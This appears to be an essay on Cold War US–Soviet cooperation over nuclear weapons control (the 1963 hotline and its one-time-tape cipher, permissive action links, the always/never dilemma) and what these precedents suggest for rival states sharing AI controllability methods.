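# Cold War Cooperation Between Rivals on Controlling Dangerous Weapons, and What It Implies for AI

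## Why a state may want its rival to keep control of its weapons

During the Cold War and for some years after it, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) helped each other keep nuclear weapons under control while they remained rivals. In 1963 they set up a direct line between their capitals. In the same decade, American officials told their Soviet counterparts about the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The two countries signed agreements on nuclear accidents in 1971 and on naval incidents in 1972. In the 1990s the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, and laboratory scientists from the two countries worked together on guarding warheads.

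The idea has come up again for artificial intelligence. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for warnings about serious AI incidents, and some officials and researchers want rival states to go further and share techniques for keeping AI systems under control. The nuclear cases are the best record of when rivals have cooperated in these ways and when they have refused.

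### Accidental, unauthorized and deliberate use

Accidental use is a detonation or launch that nobody ordered, caused by a fault, a fire or another mishap. Use is unauthorized when someone who holds or seizes a weapon uses it without an order from the legitimate authority. Deliberate use is use ordered by that authority.

Accidents with nuclear weapons have been fairly common. According to *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, an explosion in Arkansas threw a missile and its nine-megaton warhead into the surrounding countryside, and only a safety mechanism inside the weapon prevented a nuclear detonation. American aircraft have also accidentally dropped nuclear weapons on the Carolinas, Spain and Greenland. American weapons laboratories work to a standard that allows each weapon a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental nuclear detonation.

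Engineers treat protection against accidents and protection against people as separate jobs. *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, an American technical paper, divides the requirement into two parts: weapons must respond safely in accidents, and unauthorized people must be unable to obtain or detonate them. A casing that survives a fire will not stop a sergeant who knows the arming procedure. A coded lock will, but it may not protect the weapon in a fire. Devices and procedures that prevent unauthorized use are called use control. Custody rules determine who may physically hold warheads and who may release them.

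Neither sort of protection stops deliberate use, since both are designed to let a proper order through. But an accident in one state can lead another to use its weapons deliberately. Suppose that during a crisis an electrical fault launches a single Soviet missile, and for some minutes nobody in Moscow can explain it. American radars detect the missile. One missile would make a poor surprise attack, but the officers at the screens cannot tell whether it is alone or the first of several hundred, which would destroy many American missiles and bombers on the ground. The president has a few minutes to decide, and he orders a launch. The two countries are now at war because of a Soviet electrical fault, even though every American lock and procedure worked as designed.

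Something similar happened in 1983, though with less evidence of an attack. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker when the warning system reported five American missiles. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, protocol required him to report the launch to his superiors, but he judged it a false alarm. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast attributes the error to light reflecting off clouds. There was no missile, so nothing could confirm the warning. If the United States had accidentally launched one, Petrov would have had much less reason to doubt his screen.

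The main reason to help a rival is that a state's own locks and guards, however much it spends on them, do not protect it from the other side's faults. A warhead stolen in one country can also go off in another. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) quotes American guidance that covers loss and theft as well as accidental and unauthorized use, but that guidance applies only to American weapons. The United States depended on Soviet guidance, engineering and discipline to keep Soviet weapons under control.

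### The always/never problem

Governments want two things from a nuclear weapon, and the title of *Always/Never*, a documentary from the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, refers to both: the weapon must always work if called upon, and must never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. Controls that serve the second aim can interfere with the first, so a state may not install as many as it could, which leaves room for a rival to help. The engineering alone is hard, because a weapon may lie dormant for up to 30 years, by Sandia's account, and must still be available at once.

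The political scientist Peter Feaver named this problem the "always/never dilemma." Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents and organizations, used the phrase in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan wrote that political authorities had asked the military commands "to do the impossible" by being ready to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at any time while never letting anything go wrong.

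Many measures that serve one of the two aims damage the other. Feaver (2017), testifying to the US Senate, gave the example of pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. This serves "always", because an enemy can no longer win by killing the president. But it also lets more people start a nuclear war, and one of them may be confused or disobedient. Coded locks make unauthorized use harder, but a unit that has lost contact with its capital cannot get the code, so an enemy who cuts the communications has in effect disarmed it.

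American presidents moved between the two aims. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, defence officials pressed Harry Truman to hand the atomic stockpile over to the armed services. He refused, telling them that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, and kept the stockpile in civilian custody. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) takes this account from the diary of the civilian official who ran the Atomic Energy Commission. Truman later relaxed his position. By January 1961, when Dwight Eisenhower's staff briefed the incoming John F. Kennedy, the president's emergency satchel held a book of advance authorizations for using atomic weapons, so that an attack could not catch the country by surprise.

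War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, describes states shifting between "delegative" postures, which spread authority over weapons downwards, and "assertive" ones, which hold it at the top. The "dead hand" is an extreme way to ensure that weapons can always be used, because it is meant to guarantee a launch even after an enemy has killed the leadership.

A state has every reason to want its rival's weapons never to go off without orders, but little reason to help ensure that they always work when ordered. The ideal help would therefore stop the weapons from going off without orders and add nothing to their value in war. Few measures do both. A government that trusts its locks may feel able to spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them on alert, in which case the help has made the rival stronger. The recipient, in turn, worries that a lock from an enemy might fail to open when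 needed, or that the enemy knows how to jam it.

### Four kinds of help, and how they differ from arms control

The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. All the nuclear cases would fit that definition. But McDonnell (2023) observes in *Working with the Adversary* that the term has since narrowed in common usage. In the narrow sense, arms control sets limits on how many missiles a state may have, of what type, or whether it may test them. The cases here mostly set no such limits, and they fall into four groups.

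Communication channels, of which the 1963 hotline is the clearest example, let one government ask the other what is happening, or tell it. They don't limit weapons, so both sides remain free to build more missiles. A channel would clearly help in the scenario above, provided that Moscow knows what has happened and Washington believes what Moscow says.

Rules of conduct govern how forces behave when they meet, or what a government does when something has gone wrong. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, restricts how warships and aircraft manoeuvre near each other but does not limit the size of either navy. The 1971 accidents agreement combines rules with communication, since it sets duties and requires the parties to notify each other. Specialists often call both channels of communication and rules of conduct confidence-building measures, meaning arrangements that make a rival's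 conduct easier to understand or predict without limiting its forces.

A state shares control technology when it passes on devices, designs or know-how that stop weapons from being used without authority. Examples include what American officials told the Soviets about permissive action links (PALs) and the later work between the laboratories on warhead security. Such help strengthens the rival's control over its weapons without reducing their number or capability, whereas arms control is usually meant to reduce one or the other.

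Paid assistance means that one side funds work on the other's weapons. The main case is Cooperative Threat Reduction, an American programme begun in 1991 and usually called Nunn-Lugar after its two Senate sponsors. It comes closest to arms control because some of the money went on dismantling missiles and bombers, though separate treaties set the ceilings on weapons. The programme also raised a worry about fungibility, the degree to which aid for one purpose frees the recipient's own money for another, such as new weapons.

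A state that teaches its rival to build better locks for its weapons also has less need to check for cheating than it would under an arms control agreement. Arms control needs inspectors or satellites because a government that has promised to scrap a hundred missiles gains by secretly keeping ten. A rival that wants better locks usually gains nothing by leaving them off. But if it fears that a lock could stop a weapon from working when ordered, or if the lock is expensive or slows things down, it may not use what it has learned.

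### A "permissive action link for AI"

AI controllability methods are techniques for making an AI system do what its operators intend, reveal when it does not, and stop when told to. An operator might use them on a system that writes software, runs a power grid or picks out targets. The three categories of nuclear use also apply to AI: a system can cause harm that nobody ordered, a thief or an insider can misuse it, and its lawful operators can order it to do damage. But unlike a warhead, an AI agent chooses among courses of action, so some accidents with AI may look from outside like a person's deliberate act. A rival would have the same trouble telling them apart as the officers in front of the radar screens. As with PALs, these methods offer little protection against operators who mean harm, because they make the system more obedient to its operators.

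The phrase "permissive action link for AI" came out of American defence policy. Jason Matheny was raising the idea in 2020, when he was a commissioner at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*). Congress had set up the Commission to work out how to bring AI rapidly into American military operations (Klare 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*), so the proposal to help rivals came from a body whose main purpose was to outcompete them.

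The Commission's reasoning resembled the nuclear argument. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 report, NSCAI rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons and expressed confidence in American testing. It found little evidence that competitors had equally rigorous procedures, and warned that unchecked global use of such weapons could unintentionally escalate a conflict. American testing cannot fix a Chinese or Russian system that misfires. Among other measures, the Commission wanted the government to fund research on features that would stop unauthorized users from operating or reprogramming autonomous weapons.

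The commissioners suggested that the United States could, where appropriate, share such methods with Russia and China, and they cited the PAL as the precedent. (They dated that sharing to the 1970s, although American officials did much of it in the 1960s.) But they were unsure whether AI had any equivalent of the PAL, a technology that would lower the risk of accidental or unauthorized escalation without greatly improving the system's military performance. The helper therefore faces the always/never problem too, because a method that makes an AI system reliably follow its operators' intentions may well be what makes it worth deploying.

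*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that reason from nuclear weapons to AI and collects broader objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That seems right, but anyone who uses these cases has to explain why cooperation was possible. For example, they have to explain what about the locks, and about the two governments, allowed the United States to tell the Soviet Union about them.

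McDonnell studied three early Cold War attempts at nuclear cooperation: Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual overflights, which Moscow rejected within two weeks; the test moratorium of 1958–1961, which held for nearly three years before the Soviet Union resumed testing; and the bargain over nuclear sharing in NATO that opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He concluded that cooperation did better when neither side expected to gain on the other, when leaders took a long view, and when cheating was hard to hide. He names nuclear safety and security as an area where neither side has to gain more than the other. However, his three cases concern inspection, testing and the spread of weapons, and none involved giving a rival technology to control its weapons.

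The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied such transfers, and in Hatz's summary he stresses the complexity of the technology and the trust between the parties. Sharing the more complex safety and security technologies takes more than a description. Engineers from both sides have to work together, and each side then risks revealing secrets to the other. Applying the nuclear example to AI requires knowing which of these features made the nuclear arrangements work and whether methods for controlling AI share them.

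## The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter between the American and Soviet leaders could take half a day to arrive. On 26 October, Khrushchev offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). A messenger delivered his letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time, and it reached the White House about eleven and a half hours later, at 9:15 p.m. in Washington. Staff had to translate each letter, encode it, send it and decode it at the other end. In the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says this could take up to 24 hours.

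*Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962) left Washington at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, some 34 hours after the messenger had reached the embassy. By then Khrushchev had changed his terms. In Plokhy's account, he woke that morning to find that no invasion had come, decided that the Americans were backing down, and demanded more. Kennedy now had two conflicting offers and replied to the milder one.

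Both leaders began publishing their messages because the press and radio were faster than diplomatic channels. Kennedy gave his reply of 27 October to the press. The next day he answered the version of Khrushchev's message broadcast on Soviet radio because, as he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), the official text had not yet reached him.

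The idea of a direct line was older than the crisis. Schelling had proposed one in 1958, and in 1960 the editor of the American magazine *Parade* campaigned for a telephone between the two leaders. *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990) reports that State Department officials did not want the president talking to the Soviet leader behind their backs, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. Moscow would discuss a line only as part of general disarmament. It dropped that condition after the crisis and, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), surprised Washington by accepting the American proposal on 5 April 1963. The negotiators settled the details in only nineteen sessions.

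### The memorandum

The two governments set up the line by signing a *Memorandum of Understanding* in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The line was for "use in time of emergency". Each government would run the part on its own territory and ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of messages from the other side. Neither leader had to use the line or reply to a message.

An annex of seven clauses covers the practical details. A telegraph cable running from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow would carry messages in both directions at once. Operators would coordinate their work over a radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, and switch the messages to it if the cable failed.

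Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, so that each government's own staff could translate the messages it received. Each side gave the other four teleprinters that printed in the sender's alphabet, with manuals and a year's spare parts. The fourth clause covered encryption. The next two let technical agencies on both sides settle operating questions and required them to follow international telegraph standards. Under the last clause, the United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, and the two split the cost of the section in between.

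The annex provides for text only, although the *Parade* campaign had imagined a telephone. Thacher explains that leaders speaking off the cuff through interpreters could easily misunderstand each other and could not take back what they had said. A written message gave the recipient time to translate it properly and consult advisers, and it left an exact record. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), an article on the line's equipment, also describes a technical obstacle. Voice encryption good enough for heads of government hardly existed in the 1960s, and the better methods that came in the 1970s were national secrets.

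### How one-time tape works

The cable ran through four other countries, and anyone along the route might have tapped it. The two governments therefore needed a strong cipher, but neither would reveal its own ciphers to the other. They chose a method called one-time tape.

A teleprinter sends each character as five signals, written here as ones and zeros. In the international teleprinter code the letter A is 11000. The sender's cipher machine reads each character of the message together with one character of the key, a paper tape of random characters. It compares the two digit by digit and sends a 0 where they match and a 1 where they differ. If the tape has 10110 at that point, the A goes out as 01110. In the other capital, a machine with an identical tape compares 01110 with 10110 in the same way and recovers 11000. The operators then destroy the used tape.

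An eavesdropper who intercepts 01110 learns nothing about which letter was sent. For every letter, there is a key character that would have produced 01110, and on a random tape all of those key characters are equally likely. Likewise, a whole intercepted message could stand for any text of the same length, and no amount of computing can identify the true one.

This holds only if the key is random, since an eavesdropper could predict a tape with a pattern in it. The key must also be as long as the message, because a shorter tape would have to start again from the beginning. And nobody may ever use it twice. Write ⊕ for the digit-by-digit comparison, and suppose an operator enciphers two messages, P₁ and P₂, with the same key K. An eavesdropper can compare the two intercepted texts with each other:

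(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The key has cancelled out, so the eavesdropper can guess that one message contains "Mr. Chairman", try the phrase at each position, and see where it produces readable words in the other message.

The secrecy depended entirely on the tape, so the machine could be one that anyone could buy. The two governments used a Norwegian model, the ETCRRM II, which sold for about $1,000. The United States supplied four to Moscow, and the Soviet Union paid for them. A Soviet engineer who took one apart would have learned nothing about how the United States protected its other messages. Thacher adds that the negotiators did not consider the latest cipher devices, and that neither side wanted to reveal how much it knew about the other's equipment.

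Each government also made the tapes for the messages it sent. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the Russians insisted on producing their own. Neither side had to trust the other's random numbers, because a carelessly made American tape would have exposed only American messages. Under the memorandum, American tapes travelled to Moscow through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and Soviet tapes travelled the other way through the American embassy in Moscow. (Crypto Museum has each country's couriers delivering through its own embassy in the other capital, so practice may have differed from the text.)

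Washington and Moscow could easily share the cipher because its method was public and the machine was sold commercially. Sharing would have been much harder if a secure line had required either side's best secret equipment.

### The 1967 war

The line opened on 30 August 1963. Washington tested it with the sentence about the quick brown fox, and Moscow sent back a poetic description of the setting sun. Crypto Museum lists an American use that November, when Kennedy was assassinated. However, the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchanges dates the first substantive message to 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, the morning war broke out between Israel, supported by the United States, and Arab states supported by the Soviet Union. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked President Lyndon Johnson to help stop the fighting and to use his influence on Israel. They exchanged 20 messages before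 the war ended on 10 June.

The exchanges began awkwardly. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon and had technicians extend it to the White House. Johnson's first message addressed the Soviet premier as "Comrade Kosygin" because American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts for the proper form of address. The Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them. The story comes from Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow. Davis later recorded his recollections in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

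On 6 June Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a prompt withdrawal. Moscow could now reach the White House in minutes, but Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours. Moscow also had trouble coordinating with its own envoy at the United Nations, who in the meantime agreed to a ceasefire without withdrawal. Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted the version with withdrawal, which was better for Moscow's allies.

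Thompson thought the best use of the line came on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American aircraft were flying to the scene. Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and why the aircraft were in the air. Thompson said this made a big impression on the Russians. Moscow could also check Johnson's account, because Soviet forces were watching the American fleet.

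Two days later Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped its operations in Syria within hours, the Soviet Union would take action, "including military." Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that the word "military" was there. According to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Moscow sent the message at 8:48 a.m., a translator read it out in English at 9:00, and Johnson had it at 9:05. That took seventeen minutes, compared with eleven and a half hours in 1962.

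Johnson's advisers could not tell whether Kosygin was right about the Israeli advance. CIA director Richard Helms tried to find out through friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus. Johnson sent a calm reply and approved turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. According to Helms's account in Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, the advisers expected the Soviet submarines following the fleet to report the turn to Moscow at once. The State Department's history of the agreement, in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, credits the hotline with preventing misunderstanding of American fleet movements. That fits 8 June, but on 10 June Johnson used the fleet's movement as a signal.

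The crisis eased when Israel accepted a ceasefire. Miller points out that by then Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, so it is hard to say how much the messages contributed.

### Later crises and new equipment

Thacher lists further uses during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Crypto Museum lists later uses, up to the aftermath of the Iraq war in 2003. The total number of uses was still classified when Thacher wrote.

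Some of these messages were meant to pressure the other side. Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he helped draft the 1971 message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the line to send the toughest message of his presidency, about Afghanistan.

The original cable was fragile. Thacher, citing press reports, lists cuts by a Danish bulldozer, a Finnish farmer's plough, a manhole fire in Maryland and a Soviet freighter, as well as the theft of 20 feet of cable. In 1971, during the strategic arms talks, the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through the commercial Intelsat system and one through Soviet Molniya satellites. On the same day, they signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that made the line a channel for urgent warnings. The satellite circuits entered service in January 1978. The old cable stayed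 as a backup, and the radio circuit through Tangier closed.

The hotline's teleprinters handled only 66 words a minute. Under a 1984 agreement, the two sides added fax machines, which could send a page, including maps and charts, in 6 to 15 seconds. Washington agreed to supply both sides' encryption keys for the fax link until the Soviet Union could make its own. This was a notable concession by Moscow, which had insisted in 1963 on making the keys for its own messages. The two sides retired the teleprinters in 1988, and email replaced fax in 2008.

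Moscow was willing to improve the link between leaders at a very tense time, but it refused other American proposals from the same period, including a separate direct line between the two militaries.

### Did the line matter?

None of the known exchanges on the hotline clearly prevented a war, though the *Liberty* message probably came closest. Thacher concludes that crisis lines helped deter war, citing how often leaders used this one and how the two governments kept improving it even when relations were bad, but this evidence shows only that they found the line useful.

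The hotline was least suited to handling an accidental launch, the danger people most often cite for it. If an electrical fault launched a single Soviet missile, Moscow would have about half an hour to warn Washington before it landed. The message of 10 June took seventeen minutes to reach Johnson, even though he was already awake, and a president would also have to believe the warning. Later equipment shortened the delay but could not make a warning easier to believe. The line also could not be relied on once a war had begun. Schelling had argued that stopping a nuclear war would require some way for the two sides to talk, but Miller quotes a 1991 judgement by the strategist Desmond Ball that this link could not survive a nuclear exchange.

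Fast communication can also do harm. Messages between leaders may arrive before reports from diplomats and intelligence officers, and a leader who receives an ultimatum may feel he must answer at once. A government can also use a hotline to threaten or deceive as easily as to reassure.

Leaders also had other ways to reach each other, which lends some support to the view that the hotline was mostly symbolic. On the first morning of the 1967 war, the American secretary of state wrote to his Soviet counterpart more than two hours before Kosygin used the line. But even the symbolism had some value, because setting up the link showed each government that the other took the risk of an unwanted war seriously. Schelling called the hotline "not a great idea, just a good one", which seems about right. It cost little, gave away no secrets and didn't make false explanations more believable, and it let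 a leader with a true explanation deliver it quickly.

### When one side does not want to talk

American officials considered proposing a hotline to China as early as 1971, but the two countries did not agree on one until April 1998. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials in Beijing telephoned their Chinese contacts for hours but got no answer.

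In February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. Its defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Better equipment would not have helped in either case. Officials may stay silent because their leaders have not decided what to say, because only those at the top have authority to speak, or as a protest. A government that wants foreign aircraft to stay away from its coast may also not want to make their flights safer by promising to answer the telephone after every collision. Calls on the two countries' planned AI incident channel could go unanswered for similar reasons. In 1967, by contrast, both leaders wanted to talk. Before Kosygin would begin, the Soviet side asked more than once when Johnson would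 be at the machine.

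## Telling the Soviet Union about nuclear locks, 1961–1969

At about the time the American and Soviet governments were arranging the hotline, American officials were telling Soviet scientists about permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks for nuclear weapons. The officials described the idea in general terms and did not hand over any locks or designs.

### How a PAL works

A nuclear weapon has a shell of ordinary explosive around a core of plutonium or uranium. Detonators must set off the shell with precise timing to produce a nuclear explosion, and they need high-voltage electricity to fire. A PAL probably works by breaking the circuit to the detonators, so they get no power until someone enters the right code.

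The details of PALs are secret, but Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, pieced together a likely design from laboratory publications and documents released under freedom-of-information law. He thinks the first electromechanical PALs controlled several switches with rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, and that newer ones use a microprocessor. Some weapons had only a mechanical combination lock, a type that still made up half of all American PALs in 1981.

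A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible codes. A thief who needs ten seconds for each guess can try them all in about 28 hours, and on average will find the right one in half that time. So a simple coded switch gives the owner a day or so at most to recover the weapon.

Now let the lock accept only ten tries before it disables the weapon. The thief has ten chances in 10,000, or one in a thousand, and time no longer helps him. For a random code of *d* digits and *n* permitted tries, the chance of guessing it is *n*/10ᵈ. More recent PALs use 6 or 12 digits, according to Bellovin, so ten tries would succeed one time in 100,000 or one time in 100 billion. (Ten is an invented figure. Bellovin reports only that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes.)

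A thief who cannot guess the code will try to bypass the lock. Bypassing the early PALs was difficult but possible, and some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Designers later wrapped the vital parts in a tamper-resistant skin. One of them compared bypassing a PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end." Bellovin found no sign that anyone could bypass the newest type, Category F.

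The idea of a PAL was fairly safe to talk about because the lock does not contain the secret that opens it. An engineer who takes one apart should not learn how to arm the weapon, and knowing that a captured American warhead needed a code would not help a Soviet soldier use it. The hotline's cipher machines were similar, since their security depended on the tape.

The code does have to be secret, though. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, reported that the launch code for American strategic missiles was for years a row of eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that the story confuses PALs with other use control systems, but neither kind of device would stop people on the base if they all knew the code.

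To prevent accidental detonation, American weapons have a separate device that blocks detonation until it receives a particular pattern of 24 ones and zeros. It locks up if a single digit is wrong. Engineers chose a pattern that a fire or a short circuit would almost never produce. They did not classify the pattern, because keeping it secret would not make an accident any less likely to produce it.

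### Kennedy's order for Europe

The Americans first wanted PALs because of their own allies. In the 1950s Washington feared a massive Soviet tank invasion of Western Europe but lacked the political support to keep a large enough army there. It relied instead on nuclear weapons, including artillery shells, land mines and anti-aircraft missiles, and stationed many of them with NATO countries. By law only the president could authorize their use, but in practice some were mounted on allied fighter-bombers on alert.

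The congressional committee on atomic energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of those bombs, according to a history that OpEdNews reposted. The same history also describes a worry that front-line commanders might decide on their own to fire nuclear weapons if a stronger conventional force overran them. Quarrels between allies were another concern, because Greece and Turkey hated each other and both had American weapons on their soil.

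Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the choices in a memorandum of 29 May 1962. Kennedy could put locks on all the weapons in Europe, or only on those that combined quick reaction, high yield and long range, such as Jupiter missiles and the aircraft on alert. He could lock only the weapons assigned to allies, or those of American units as well. Wiesner admitted that the equipment had limitations, but he expected it to give "probably decisive" protection against "individual psychotics" and to deter units from using their weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat.

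Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. He also told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission to study urgently whether more advanced locks were feasible and desirable (White House, 1962).

The armed services had strongly opposed PALs. Officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and they feared that a lock would make the weapon less reliable, another case of the always/never problem. In Bellovin's account, the generals came around because they could now put tactical nuclear weapons closer to the front, since Soviet troops could not use a locked weapon if they captured it.

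The United States was slow to install the locks. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to fit PALs to Minuteman, its new intercontinental missile, until it had a feasibility report (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974. So when American officials began recommending locks to Moscow, they were far from having fitted them to their whole arsenal.

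### How the idea reached Moscow

An article in the *Saturday Evening Post* made the idea of such locks public in 1961, so Soviet diplomats could have read about it. The United States began deliberately informing the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis. On 19 December 1962, John McNaughton, one of McNamara's senior officials, described the American PAL system in general terms in a speech at an international arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. According to the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who reconstructed the episode in 1987, Kennedy and McNamara had decided that the Soviet leaders should know about the system.

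The next year scientists took the matter up privately. The Pugwash conferences, which brought together researchers from both blocs to discuss disarmament, met in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, in 1963. American scientists there reportedly explained PALs to their Soviet colleagues with the administration's blessing. Another meeting took place in Chicago that year. The Americans are also said to have used a film about the two-man rule, under which no single person can carry out the steps needed to use a nuclear weapon. A film can convey most of a procedure like this, but building a PAL requires more than a lecture can provide.

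American law was one reason for sharing only the concept. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had forbidden the transfer of nuclear information to any other state, and Congress loosened the rule in the 1950s only for allies. Engineering was another reason, because fitting a lock requires knowing which circuits in the warhead to interrupt. To help, Americans would have had to see inside a Soviet warhead or show the Soviets how a lock fitted inside an American one. The Soviets also had good reason to distrust a lock made by their enemy.

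A general description avoided all of this, but it left Soviet engineers with the hard work of designing a lock that would still open after years in storage and that a skilled technician could not bypass.

Some officials were willing to go further. In 1965 a presidential committee on nuclear proliferation, chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, concluded that the United States should consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union develop safety devices and something else that censors deleted from the published text. One member later recalled that the committee had discussed giving PALs to other nuclear states, so Caldwell thought it plausible that the missing words referred to PALs.

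### The argument over telling them

Those in favour of telling the Soviet Union believed that locks on Soviet weapons would make the United States safer, since locks on American weapons could not stop a rogue Soviet crew. They also thought both countries benefited when Moscow's civilian leaders had firm control of Soviet weapons.

The missile crisis seemed to show that Moscow lacked that control. The Soviet Union had not put its missile forces on full alert, and the Kennedy administration suspected this was partly because Soviet leaders did not trust their own command arrangements. According to Caldwell, this is why McNaughton gave his speech.

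But opponents could draw the opposite lesson from the same facts. If distrust of their own weapons had held Soviet leaders back in October 1962, that distrust had helped the United States. With reliable locks, Soviet leaders might go to full alert in the next crisis, with missiles ready to fire within minutes, and Washington would have to bargain under that threat. Opponents also feared a backlash at home, because the administration would be helping the Soviet Union secure its nuclear weapons only weeks after the Soviets had tried to base some of them in Cuba.

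Making the disclosure in a general talk at a university partly addressed the domestic worry, because critics could not point to any secret or piece of equipment that had been handed over. For the same reason, the talk helped the Soviet Union only a little.

### Do safer weapons invite more risk?

The full-alert argument resembles a familiar one about seatbelts. A driver who feels safer with a belt may drive faster, which gives back some of the safety and puts pedestrians in more danger. This does happen with nuclear weapons. Some American generals accepted PALs because they could then move warheads nearer the front, which gave back some of the safety the locks added.

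Whether the extra risk outweighs the protection depends on the size of each. Suppose each day on full alert carries a small chance *p* of unauthorized use and a small chance *q* of war starting another way, such as through a false alarm or a frightened opponent's first strike. Over *d* days, the risk is roughly *d*(*p* + *q*). A lock that prevents nine in ten unauthorized uses lowers it to *d*(*p*/10 + *q*).

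If *p* and *q* are equal, the daily risk falls from 2 units to 1.1, and Moscow could spend about 80% more days on alert before the total risk returned to its original level. But if *q* is nine times *p*, the daily risk falls only from 10 units to 9.1, and 10% more days on alert would cancel the gain. Nobody knows the true values, but the objection is strong only if alerts are dangerous mainly for reasons that a lock does not affect, and if the lock is what persuades leaders to order more alerts.

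The first condition is plausible. For example, a PAL would not have helped Petrov with his false alarm in 1983. The second condition is much more doubtful, because Soviet leaders had other reasons for restraint in 1962.

The Warsaw Pact declared a joint military alert on 23 October, the day after Kennedy announced on television that there were missiles in Cuba (Kramer 1995, *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* says the Soviet Union also raised its nuclear alert level, though not as high as the American one, which was one step short of general war.

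Raising the missiles' readiness would have been hard. The early Soviet missiles were few, could not stay ready for long, and stood on duty without their warheads, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Separate units stored the warheads and would have had to bring them out and fit them, and coded locks would not have made this faster.

Soviet leaders may also have feared how Washington would interpret an alert. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of the command system the Soviet Union later built, describes high alert as potentially destabilizing because the other side could take it as a sign of willingness to strike. It says the order would probably have to come from the supreme commander, after careful thought about the consequences. Installing locks would not make a leader with this fear more willing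 to order an alert.

Soviet missiles became readier to launch in the second half of the 1960s, when crews began to keep them in silos with the warheads attached. The opponents had feared a change like this, but the Soviet Union moved to the riskier posture without waiting for good locks. Podvig attributes the change to new missiles that could hold a higher state of readiness, and he says that Soviet planners paid little attention to command and control procedures for most of that decade.

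The feared crisis did not come either. According to the Arms Control Association, neither side ever again raised its alert as high as in 1962. This evidence is limited because no later crisis was as bad as the Cuban Missile Crisis, but if locks encouraged full alerts, we would have expected at least one more.

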